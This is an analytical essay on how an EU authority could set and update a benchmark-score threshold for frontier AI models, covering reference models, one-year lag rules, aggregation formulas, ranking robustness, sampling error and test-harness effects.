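A reference model is easy to explain, and the authority can test it again whenever the benchmarks change. But the rule has to name an exact version, because versions of the same model can score differently. Epoch AI's table lists three versions of GPT-4o, with scores from 128.8 to 129.4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 128.97, scores above the May 2024 version and below the August one.

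To set the line by risk analysis, the authority starts from a harm, works out what a model must be able to do to contribute to it, and looks for the score at which models can do it. Suppose analysts decided that the danger begins when a model can complete software tasks twice as long as GPT-5 can. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the index roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. GPT-5 scores 150, so the line would be 155, and it would stay there until the analysts changed their minds. Converting the time horizon to a score is easier than showing that tasks of this length matter for the harm, which has to be done first. The relationship between scores and time horizons may also have changed since the launch.

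The same conversion helps interpret a fixed distance between scores. A model 15 points behind the best one would be three doublings behind, so it could complete tasks about an eighth as long.

A natural gap between groups of models would give the authority a non-arbitrary place to set the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly say that an updated threshold should separate the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the most capable model outside that group. Their table of 33 models has no obvious gap for this. Among the stronger models, the widest gap is 0.44 points, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A threshold there would leave six models in the class, while one in the 0.43-point gap below o1-mini would leave three. The widest gaps in the whole table are near the bottom, where several test runs probably failed.

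The Epoch index doesn't offer a clear place for the line either. In September 2026 its widest gap near the top was the 4.5 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and a line there would put one model in the class. A line at the next widest gap, 2.2 points, would put five in it. Below that, adjacent scores are less than one point apart all the way down to 150.

### GPT-4o and its possible successors

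Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend using a reference model to set the line and suggest picking one that the regulator considers borderline. They call their own choice, GPT-4o as of February 2025, arbitrary. Setting the line at its score of 0.99 puts nine of the 33 models in the class, including GPT-4o itself. By July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice. The regulator would make the actual choice by weighing legal, policy and risk considerations.

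That change would shrink the class considerably. Of the models in Epoch AI's table that were out by the end of July 2025, about 50 score at least as high as GPT-4o, and 11 score at least as high as Claude Sonnet 4. On the Epoch index, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are about 14 points above GPT-4o. Neither is in the proposal's table, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 2.79 there, and only o3-mini scored higher.

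The choice between the two candidates also affects at least one company, Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 142.3 and o1 scores 142.7, so Anthropic would have no extra duties for Claude Sonnet 4 if o1 were the reference. The proposal has no rule for picking the next reference, which allows lobbying at every update. A time lag can provide a rule by automatically making the best model from a year earlier the reference.

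### Screening before the full test

The line matters only for models that get as far as the final calculation. The proposal's tiered procedure screens out weaker ones in two earlier steps, with illustrative percentages:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. A model is exempt if it scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively".
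3. The rest take the other benchmarks, including the expensive agent tests, and receive an overall score.

The "and" in the second step could mean that a model is exempt only if both results are too low, or that one low result is enough. Of the 14 models in the table that pass the first step, 11 reach both percentages and Llama 3.1 70B reaches neither. The two readings give different results only for the other two. Llama 3.1 405B got 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, while Claude 3 Opus got 44.4% and 37.7%. Both score well below GPT-4o overall, so in this case the ambiguity affects only the cost of testing.

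Whether one low result is enough for an exemption could decide the outcome for a model with other results. A model that got 80% on MMLU-Pro, 39% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval would score 2.06 under the proposal's equation, about twice GPT-4o's score. If one low result is enough, this model is exempt before anyone calculates its score, even though the formula allows high results to compensate for a low one. Requiring both results to be low avoids the problem here, and would mean full tests for only two more models in the table.

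The screening percentages also have to move with the line. GPT-4o, the current reference model, passes the second step by only 3.9 and 2.6 percentage points. If the authority adopted o1 as the reference but kept the same percentages, many models with no chance of reaching the line would go through the expensive tests.

### Definitions by time lag

Some definitions of frontier AI already use a time lag. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any general-purpose AI that is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The paper uses this definition to identify where independent auditors should check a company's safety and security claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, instead compares a model with those that developers deployed at least 12 months earlier.

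These tests can give different answers when a developer first offers a model to a few customers. The model may set a record months before anyone would call it deployed, so the 12 months would start later if counted from deployment. The rule also has to specify how to treat ties. A model that matches the best model from a year earlier is no more than a year behind, but it would fail a test that required a higher score.

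A law can set different duties at different lags. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of audit for frontier AI in general and a more demanding level for the companies closest to the state of the art. In the more demanding audits, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. A law could similarly attach light duties to models within a year of the record and heavier ones to models within, say, three months of it.

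### Three lines on the Epoch index

GPT-6 Astra set a record of 167 on the Epoch index on 3 September 2026. A year earlier, the best model was GPT-5, whose score the index fixes at 150. The table compares three rules as they stood when GPT-6 Astra set its record. Its counts come from Epoch AI's September table plus GPT-6 Astra, with different versions of a model counted separately.

| Rule | Line | Models in the class | GPT-5 |
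|---|---|---|---|
| Best score one year earlier | 150.0 | 42 | In the class until 7 October 2026 |
| 15 points below the best score | 152 | About 35 | Out |
| Score of GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | More than 130 | In the class until the authority changes the reference |

OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores 150.3, on 7 October 2025. Under the one-year rule, that score becomes the line on 7 October 2026, and GPT-5 would leave the class after fourteen months. In general, a record-setting model stays in the class for a year plus the time it held the record, which was two months for GPT-5.

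Models that never hold the record fall below the line sooner. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scores 149.97. It would have fallen below the line on 7 August 2026, when the line rose from 147.5, the score of OpenAI's o3-pro, to 150, the score of GPT-5. It was then less than nine months old and missed the line by 0.03 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score.

The one-year rule does give providers plenty of warning. The records of the past twelve months determine the line for the next twelve:

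| From | Line | Model that set the record |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2026 | 150.3 | GPT-5 Pro |
| 18 November 2026 | 153.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 11 December 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 5 February 2027 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
| 5 March 2027 | 158.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 23 April 2027 | 161.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 9 June 2027 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 3 September 2027 | 167 | GPT-6 Astra |

A company planning a release for next spring can already look up the line that will apply. It could not do that under the 15-point rule, which moves the line on the day a model sets a record. On 2 September 2026 the best score was 162.5, so the line would have been 147.5. GPT-6 Astra would have raised it to 152 overnight, removing about 20 models from the class. The authority could soften such jumps by setting the line 15 points below the trend in record scores instead of the latest record. Epoch AI estimates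 that the trend has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. On 3 September it stood at 165.3, which would have put the line at 150.3.

The dates in the table are firmer than the scores, which can change whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both scores were more than a point higher. Epoch AI has also published 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 153.1 in the September table. The authority should take the line and a new model's score from the same edition of the index. Otherwise, a model at 153.5 could fall on either side of a line set at Gemini 3 Pro's score, depending on which edition the line came from.

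### How often to update

Under the proposal's six-monthly reviews, the line would move on fixed dates instead of after each record. Providers could plan for those dates, but more models would change status at once. If the authority had applied the one-year rule only on 1 January and 1 July, the line would have been o1's score of 142.7 in the first half of 2026 and o3-pro's 147.5 in the second. On 1 January 2027 it would rise to GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1, and more than 30 models in the September table would leave the class that day. They would include GPT-5, which would leave almost three months later than under continuous updating.

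Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the line to move only upward. Lowering it could bring models back into the class, which they call counter-intuitive while capabilities keep improving. A line set by a time lag can fall only if a recalculation lowers an old record score, while a line set by a gap rule could fall whenever a new gap opened among lower scores.

Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to provide ways to revise or replace a threshold's measure as well as its value. If a threshold relied on a single index and that index stopped tracking what legislators care about, changing the value would not help, and the authority would need the power to adopt another score.

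### For and against a moving line

A moving line fits the EU definition, which is relative to the frontier. With GPT-4o as a permanent reference, the class would now include many small, cheap models far from the frontier, such as GPT-4.1 nano. It would also keep growing, which would strain the Commission's small AI Office. The one-year rule covers fewer than a third as many models. A moving line also makes sense for safety, because people know least about what the newest models can do, and close attention is most useful there. After a year, users and researchers have had time to find an older model's faults.

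On the other hand, moving the line doesn't change what GPT-5 can do. If it could help someone cause serious harm on 6 October 2026, it still could on 8 October. Yet its provider would no longer have the additional EU duties to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Many people may still be using it, and new tools may have made it more useful than it was at release.

Supporters of the moving line can reply that a criminal would rather use a better model, but that depends on how easy the better model is to misuse. The law would require protections on newer models and not on older ones, so the rule could make the older models more attractive. Supporters can also reply that society adapts, which is plausible for some risks, such as software flaws that people can find and repair with newer models. It is less convincing for knowledge that helps someone make a weapon, because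 a better model does not make the weapon less harmful.

The objection is to automatic release, and an authority can address it while keeping the moving line. New models could enter the class based on how they compare with the frontier, and leave only after the authority had checked that their capabilities no longer posed a serious risk. The less burdensome duties, such as incident reporting, could last as long as people use the model. This would mean a longer list of models and more work for the authority. A release rule based only on rank avoids that work, but it assumes that a model becomes less dangerous when its competitors improve.

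### If progress slows

The one-year and 15-point rules gave similar lines in September 2026 because frontier models had been improving by about 15 points a year. Before April 2024, the pace was about 8 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a 15-point gain took nearly two years.

Progress on the index almost stopped once. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, by Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, was only 0.3 points higher. In mid-March 2024 the one-year rule would have put the line at GPT-4's score. Only two models in the table, Claude 3 Opus and the original GPT-4, would have been in the class. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo, at 126.0, would have been exempt by only 0.2 points. The 15-point rule would have put the line at 111.5 and covered two dozen models, including the small open-weight model Mistral 7B.

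If progress stopped, the one-year line would rise to the best score and stay there. Models that caught up would enter the class and none would leave, while models slightly behind would be exempt from the extra duties, however dangerous they were. An authority can prevent this by setting the line at either the best score of a year ago or five points below the current best, whichever is lower. In March 2024, this rule would have put the line at 121.5 and kept GPT-4 Turbo in the class. In September 2026, it would have changed nothing, because the best score of a year earlier was already 17 points below the current best.

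Faster progress would widen the range of scores the one-year rule covers. If the best score rose by 30 points in a year, the rule would cover models up to 30 points behind the frontier, and an authority with limited staff would probably have to shorten the lag.

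## How the choice of statistic changes which models are covered

An authority can change which models are regulated by changing only the formula. With the 33 models' results and the reference model (GPT-4o) held fixed, the regulated class contains between 5 and 11 models, depending on which of five common formulas is used.

### One set of results, five formulas

Each formula gives GPT-4o a new score, which becomes the threshold. In the table below, a model that ties with GPT-4o is in the class, because the EU definition includes capabilities that match those of the most advanced models.

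| Formula | Line (GPT-4o's score) | Models in the class | Difference from the proposal's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.993 | 9 | – |
| Plain average | 63.8 | 9 | None |
| Geometric mean | 61.0 | 10 | Mistral Large joins |
| Minimum | 43.9 | 11 | GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro join |
| Maximum | 90.2 | 5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B leave |

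Mistral Large's coverage changes with the statistic because the plain average reflects differences between scores, while the geometric mean reflects their ratios. GPT-4o leads by 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro, 2.0 on GPQA-diamond and 3.6 on HumanEval, a total of 9.4 points. Mistral Large leads by 8.0 points on MATH-level-5. GPT-4o therefore has the higher plain average, 63.8 to 63.45.

In relative terms, GPT-4o's three leads over Mistral Large are 5.5%, 4.8% and 4.2%, which compound to 15.1%. Mistral Large's lead in mathematics is 16.8%, because eight points are a larger share of GPT-4o's low score of 47.6. Mistral Large therefore has the higher geometric mean, 61.2 to 61.0. It also ranks above GPT-4o on any generalised mean with an exponent below about 0.4.

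If the rule uses the minimum, Mistral Large is again not covered, because its lowest result is 41.9 and GPT-4o's is 43.9. GPT-4o mini is covered, with a minimum of 44.4, although it scores more than ten points below GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. Nova Pro ties GPT-4o at 43.9, so it is covered only if the rule includes models at the threshold. These three models all have their lowest result on GPQA-diamond, so for them the rule amounts to a threshold on that one test.

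Using each model's highest score produces the oddest outcome, because it exempts Gemini 1.5 Pro but covers GPT-4o, which Gemini beats by 2.8 points on MMLU-Pro, 17.2 on GPQA-diamond and 23.9 on MATH-level-5. Gemini's highest score is 86.0 on HumanEval, the easiest test in the suite, where GPT-4o scored 90.2.

### What the proposal's robustness tests measured

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how far the ranking changes when someone alters the data. They measured agreement between the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of models. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs reverse it, then

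tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The 33 models form 33 × 32 / 2 = 528 pairs. A tau of 0.91 means the rankings order about 23 of those pairs differently and the other 505 the same way, since (505 − 23) / 528 = 0.913.

They removed one benchmark at a time and recalculated the principal component from the other three. The first three columns below show their results. The last column instead shows how many models in the same table match or beat GPT-4o on the plain average of the remaining three benchmarks.

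| Benchmark removed | Tau | Reversed pairs | Models in the class (plain average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.913 | 23 | 11 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.928 | 19 | 10 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.920 | 21 | 7 |
| HumanEval | 0.932 | 18 | 10 |

Removing two benchmarks lowered tau to between 0.80 and 0.88, which correspond to 53 and 31 reversed pairs of models respectively. Removing MMLU-Pro and HumanEval changed the ranking most. Removing models had less effect. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed 10 of the 33 models at random, tau averaged 0.99 over 100 repetitions, and when they removed 30, it was 0.81. They also added random errors to the results. Tau was 0.97 when the errors had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points and 0.91 when they had one of 5 points.

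They concluded that the method is robust enough "for all practical intents and purposes", although they also call the analysis preliminary. The tests support the claim that the overall ranking is stable. But a trigger needs stable comparisons with the reference model, GPT-4o, because a model's legal status depends only on whether it is above or below that model. Of the 528 pairs, 32 include GPT-4o, and the order within the other 496 has no legal effect.

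A tau of 0.91 is compatible with very different legal outcomes. If all 23 reversals are among the weakest models, nobody's duties change. If instead GPT-4o falls from 9th place to 32nd while the other models keep their order, 23 pairs are also reversed, but 23 more models enter the class.

It is more useful to count the models that enter or leave the class. On the plain average, removing any benchmark except MATH-level-5 brings in Mistral Large, and removing MMLU-Pro also brings in GPT-4o mini. Removing MATH-level-5 takes out Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B. Each removal changes the status of only one or two models, but their providers are the most likely to challenge the result.

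### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Even a score from a single suite depends on a choice of statistic. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a chosen success rate, so the same curve gives a different horizon for each rate.

On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure is almost 11 times the second. A law with a one-hour threshold would cover the model if it used the 50% horizon and exempt it if it used the 80% horizon. On a logistic curve through those two points, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks.

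The choice of success rate can also change which of two models is ahead. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was the longest METR had published at the time, but its 80% horizon was shorter than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was 32 minutes. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been the reference model, Claude Opus 4.5 would have been covered at 50% and exempt at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer.

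The right success rate to use depends on the harm. Someone who uses a model to attack a computer network can often try again and can tell when an attempt has worked. If attempts are independent, three tries at 50% give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, so the 50% rate is more relevant. For harms that require a long series of steps to go right without supervision, even 80% may be too lenient.

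METR (2026) later enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The added tasks make each horizon estimate more precise, but lawmakers would still have to choose which success rate to use.

### Uneven models under stricter averages

The 33-model table contains mostly chatbots with similar strengths, so the formulas give similar results. The results differ much more for a model with a severe weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues published such a profile in 2025, giving equal weight to ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculated the overall scores with different generalised means.

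| Formula | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (exponent 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Exponent 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (exponent 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (exponent −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all exponents from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 got 0% for storing long-term memories and at least 30% for every other ability. Fourati argues that a system that can't store long-term memories is not generally intelligent, however good it is at mathematics, and that the plain average hides this weakness. He proposes the last row as a compromise, because real progress doesn't show up in scores from the strict formulas.

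GPT-5's zero should make its geometric mean zero, but the mean is 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. The tenth root of one in a million is about 0.25, so the formula multiplies the other terms by 0.25 instead of by zero. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%. Because this easily overlooked constant changes the score by more than 20 points, a regulator who adopted a geometric mean would have to specify it in the rule.

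Repairing the same weakness makes the geometric mean jump. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage but is otherwise unchanged. Its plain average would be 61%, three points above GPT-5's, while its geometric mean would be about 55%, up from GPT-5's 16%.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentage on a test depends on how hard its designers made it, so two tests can give similar percentages without measuring the same thing.

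His second example uses 17 benchmarks that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, and the choice of formula changes the order of two leading models. GPT-5.1 has the higher arithmetic mean (58.2% to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 56.5%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the higher geometric mean (42.3% to 39.7%). The reversal comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how well a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads under both formulas. A single poor result can therefore decide a model's status under a strict formula, so an authority would want to be sure that the result was real.

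### Why adding a model can reorder the others

Win rates have a different weakness, which economists know from the theory of voting. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each test as a voter that ranks the models as candidates. They then apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from 1950 about elections. Given at least three tests and three models, no method that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

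- No single test dictates the overall order.
- If every test puts A ahead of B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Win rates violate the third condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tests rank models A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B, so A and B have ten wins each and C has seven. Adding a fourth model, D, puts B ahead of A without changing any of the existing comparisons. B beats D on all nine tests, A beats D on six and C beats D on two, so B has 19 wins, A has 16 and C has nine. (Zhang and Hardt give 17 for A, which does not affect the order.)

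In the 33-model table, whether Qwen2.5 72B is covered depends on whether Llama 3.1 405B is included. With all 33 models present, the win rate puts seven in the class. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4o has 93.5 wins and Qwen2.5 72B has 92, so Qwen2.5 72B is exempt. If Llama 3.1 405B is removed, GPT-4o loses four wins, because it beat that model on every test, while Qwen2.5 72B loses two. Qwen2.5 72B is then ahead of GPT-4o, 90 to 89.5, and joins the class. Meta's decision to release Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have exempted Alibaba, which makes Qwen, from the additional duties.

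Arrow's theorem does not apply to formulas that use the scores themselves, but such formulas are sensitive to the scale of each test. Zhang and Hardt show this by replacing some correct answers in a test with random ones. This makes the test noisier but, on average, doesn't change which model does better. It also shrinks the differences between models' scores, so the test has less influence on the average across tests.

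If half the answer key for MATH-level-5 were random, models would score roughly half as much on it, and Qwen2.5 72B would lose half of its 12.7-point lead over GPT-4o on that test. Qwen's plain average would fall to 57.2, below GPT-4o's 57.9, and it would leave the class. The proposal's main method largely avoids this problem because standardising the results restores the differences to their former size. This is a better reason to prefer that method to a plain average than any difference between the two rankings.

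Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmark collections that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each collection, they calculated how much the order of the models differs between tests and searched for the irrelevant changes that would alter the overall ranking most. The more the order differed between tests, the more the overall ranking could change. No collection achieved a better trade-off between varied tests and a stable ranking than a straight line between two extremes: identical tests, which give a perfectly stable ranking, and random tests.

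A law on general-purpose models should use a broad suite of tests to measure generality, but adding tests of agents, languages or biology would probably make the ranking less stable. The four tests in the worked example mostly agree with each other, which helps explain the high values of tau. Zhang and Hardt looked for the worst possible changes to a suite, so routine revisions should change the ranking less than their results suggest. They define Kendall's tau as the share of reversed pairs, so in their paper a low value means close agreement.

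### Lessons from composite indicators

Governments have long ranked countries by indices that combine unlike things, such as health and income. Joint guidance from the OECD and the Joint Research Centre on building these indices recommends testing every index in two steps. Uncertainty analysis estimates how much the scores and ranks vary with the builder's choices, and sensitivity analysis then identifies which choices cause the variation. *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to such indices, warns that people often confuse the two.

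Analysts list the choices that a reasonable person could have made differently: which indicators to include, how to fill in missing data, how to rescale the results, what weights to use and how to combine them. A computer then recalculates the index many times, each time with a random combination of these choices. In a country index, this gives each country a range of ranks instead of a single rank. For a legal trigger, the useful output is the share of combinations that place a model in the regulated class.

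The 33-model table can be used for a small test of two choices. The authority can use the plain average or the geometric mean, and it can keep all four benchmarks or drop any one of them, which makes ten combinations. GPT-4o and six other models are in the regulated class in all ten, and 22 models are never in it. Coverage of the other four depends on the combination. Gemini 1.5 Flash is in the class in nine combinations, Qwen2.5 72B in eight, Mistral Large in seven and GPT-4o mini in two. The proposal's formula covers Qwen2.5 72B and exempts Mistral Large, although Mistral Large is in the class in nearly as many combinations.

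For the second step, take Mistral Large and write 1 where it is in the class and 0 where it is exempt.

| | All four tests | Without MMLU-Pro | Without GPQA-diamond | Without MATH-level-5 | Without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ten outcomes have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.21. The column averages, which show the effect of the choice of tests, are 0.5, 1, 1, 0 and 1. Their variance is 0.16, or 76% of the total. The row averages, which show the effect of the formula, are 0.6 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.01, or 5%. The remaining 19% comes from the two choices together, because the formula matters only when all four tests are present. For this model, an authority should worry more about its choice of tests than about the choice between these two formulas.

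Analyses of this kind are starting to appear in AI measurement. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines 809 measures of how chatbots affect their users and examines whether comparisons between models still hold under different weights and selections of benchmarks.

Composite indicators also offer a precedent for changing the formula. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines health, education and income. Until 2010 it was the plain average of three sub-indices, so a high income score could offset a low health score point for point. The programme then switched to the geometric mean to limit this offsetting.

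Replacing the plain average with the geometric mean reflected a different judgement about what matters, which not everyone would share. For a country with sub-indices of 0.8 for health, 0.6 for education and 0.2 for income, a small gain in health is worth the same as an equal gain in income under the plain average, but the gain in income is worth four times as much under the geometric mean, because the income sub-index is a quarter of the health one. In poor countries, longer lives therefore count for less relative to income than before. The programme also replaced some of the underlying data that year, so changes in countries' ranks between the 2009 and 2010 reports do not isolate the effect of the formula.

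### Whether the formula is a value judgement

Choosing a formula means deciding which errors are worse. Legislators can use statistics to see how the formulas differ, but they have to judge for themselves whether specialist or generalist models are the greater concern.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) calls such decisions "techno-normative choices". The paper is about a different part of the EU AI Act, the duty of high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but its argument also applies here. Its example is an app that looks for melanoma, a rare skin cancer. An app that always reports no cancer could be right more than 99% of the time in the general population but would be useless. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, so a regulator who picks accuracy has accepted that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

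Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that even equal weights reflect a judgment that all abilities matter equally, but a model that cannot retain anything new seems to lack more than one that is merely slow. He suggests weights from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed, based partly on research into human intelligence, and asks developers to report the equally weighted score alongside this one, with a range. If the two scores are close, using equal weights made little difference.

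The plain average of the 33-model table passes that test only within limits. If the weight of MATH-level-5 changes and the other three benchmarks share the rest equally, the same models are covered as long as MATH-level-5 has between about 19% and 28% of the weight. Above that range, Mistral Large is also covered, and below it, Qwen2.5 72B no longer is. MATH-level-5 now has 25%, so a legislator who gave mathematics slightly more weight would regulate an additional company.

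Defenders of a single score can reply that the choice of formula mostly affects a handful of models. Under all five formulas given at the start, 26 of the 33 models keep the same status, with 5 in the class and 21 outside it. Few would choose the maximum with an easy test in the suite, and if the authority rules it out, the number rises to 30. The position of the threshold also matters more than the formula. With o1-preview as the reference model instead of GPT-4o, the class shrinks to two models under four of the formulas and one under the minimum.

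The reply is correct about the table, but the share of undisputed models is easy to inflate. Adding a hundred weak models would raise it to 95% without resolving any of the disputes. The formulas also agree partly because the four tests give similar results, which would change with a broader suite. An authority can defend a simple formula for models well above or below the threshold, but it should expect to justify its choice of formula for the few in between.

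## Measurement error, test conditions and deliberate underperformance

A few test questions can change the legal status of a model close to the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.942 under the proposal's formula, 0.051 below GPT-4o. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so each extra correct answer adds 3.27/198, or about 0.017, to the score. Four more correct answers would have put Mistral Large above GPT-4o and given its provider the additional duties.

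### Sampling error

Chance alone could easily have supplied those four answers. Statisticians measure chance variation by the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured result and the one that a very large number of similar questions would give. For a test with right and wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the formula

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

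where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Mistral Large answered 41.9% of GPQA-diamond correctly, so its standard error is √(0.419 × 0.581 / 198) = 0.035. That is 3.5 percentage points, or about seven questions. Multiplied by 3.27, it becomes 0.115 on the score, more than twice the distance to the line.

HumanEval, with only 164 problems, contributes another 0.053. Errors on separate tests partly cancel, so the combined standard error of the two is about 0.13. The other two benchmarks have far more questions and add little error.

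GPT-4o's result is just as uncertain. Four fewer correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put the threshold at 0.927, below Mistral Large's score. If the two models were equally capable, a gap of at least 0.051 would still appear in about three out of four comparisons.

Gaps this small are common. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for such calculations, re-analyses a public ranking of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours are not statistically significant. Evaluators may also report standard errors that are too small. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several questions on it, and allowing for this triples the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors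 in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

In their robustness tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues counted random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points as "big perturbations", but the sampling error of a single GPQA-diamond run is larger.

### What repeated runs leave behind

Repeating the test reduces only part of this error. A language model generates text partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation. The rest of the error comes from the choice of questions. The model might score higher or lower on another 198 questions of the same kind, and repeating the first 198 does not show by how much.

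Miller separates the two errors for an imaginary test whose questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. For a test of that kind with 198 questions, his formula gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Number of runs | Error from varying answers | Error from the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
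| 6 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The proposal requires averaging three runs for GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, and a single run for MMLU-Pro. In this example, averaging three runs cuts the total error by about a quarter. Even unlimited runs would leave an error of 2.1 points, or 0.067 on the proposal's score, which is more than the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o.

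Providers might reply that the choice of questions doesn't matter if everyone faces the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this when the goal is to master a specific set of questions, as in a driving theory test with published questions. A law could also define its score as performance on a specific set, and the error after three runs would then be only 1.7 points.

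The EU definition, however, concerns capabilities in general. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Using GPQA-diamond as an example, NIST points out that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A significant difference on the benchmark's own questions would therefore not be enough for an authority to conclude that one model is more capable.

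Comparing models question by question recovers some of the lost precision. Two models tend to get the same questions wrong, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. In Wang's example, the scores of two models each run once on HumanEval must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the evaluator compares the models on each question and averages over repeated runs, 2 to 4 points are enough. To do this, an authority would have to keep the reference model's answer to every question as well as its final score.

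### A failed run and two harnesses

Test conditions can change a score much more than chance can. DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond in the 33-model table, where it kept running out of tokens. It scored 71.7%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, when Epoch AI ran the same benchmark.

Correcting that one result would raise DeepSeek-R1's score from −2.66 to −0.55. The model would still be exempt, because its other results are also very low. If those other results equalled GPT-4o's, it would score 1.90, almost twice the threshold. A fault in the test could therefore have exempted a model that belonged in the class, and its provider would have had little reason to object.

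DeepSeek-R1's failure was easy to spot because random guessing would have done better. Deciding what counts as a fair test is harder when every set-up works as intended. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, each using a different harness, the software around the model during a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

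| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A law with a 70% threshold would cover GPT-6 Astra at every effort level under the Provider Adapter harness and at none under the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000 and the best Standard run about $26,000, so a limit on test spending wouldn't explain the lower Standard scores.

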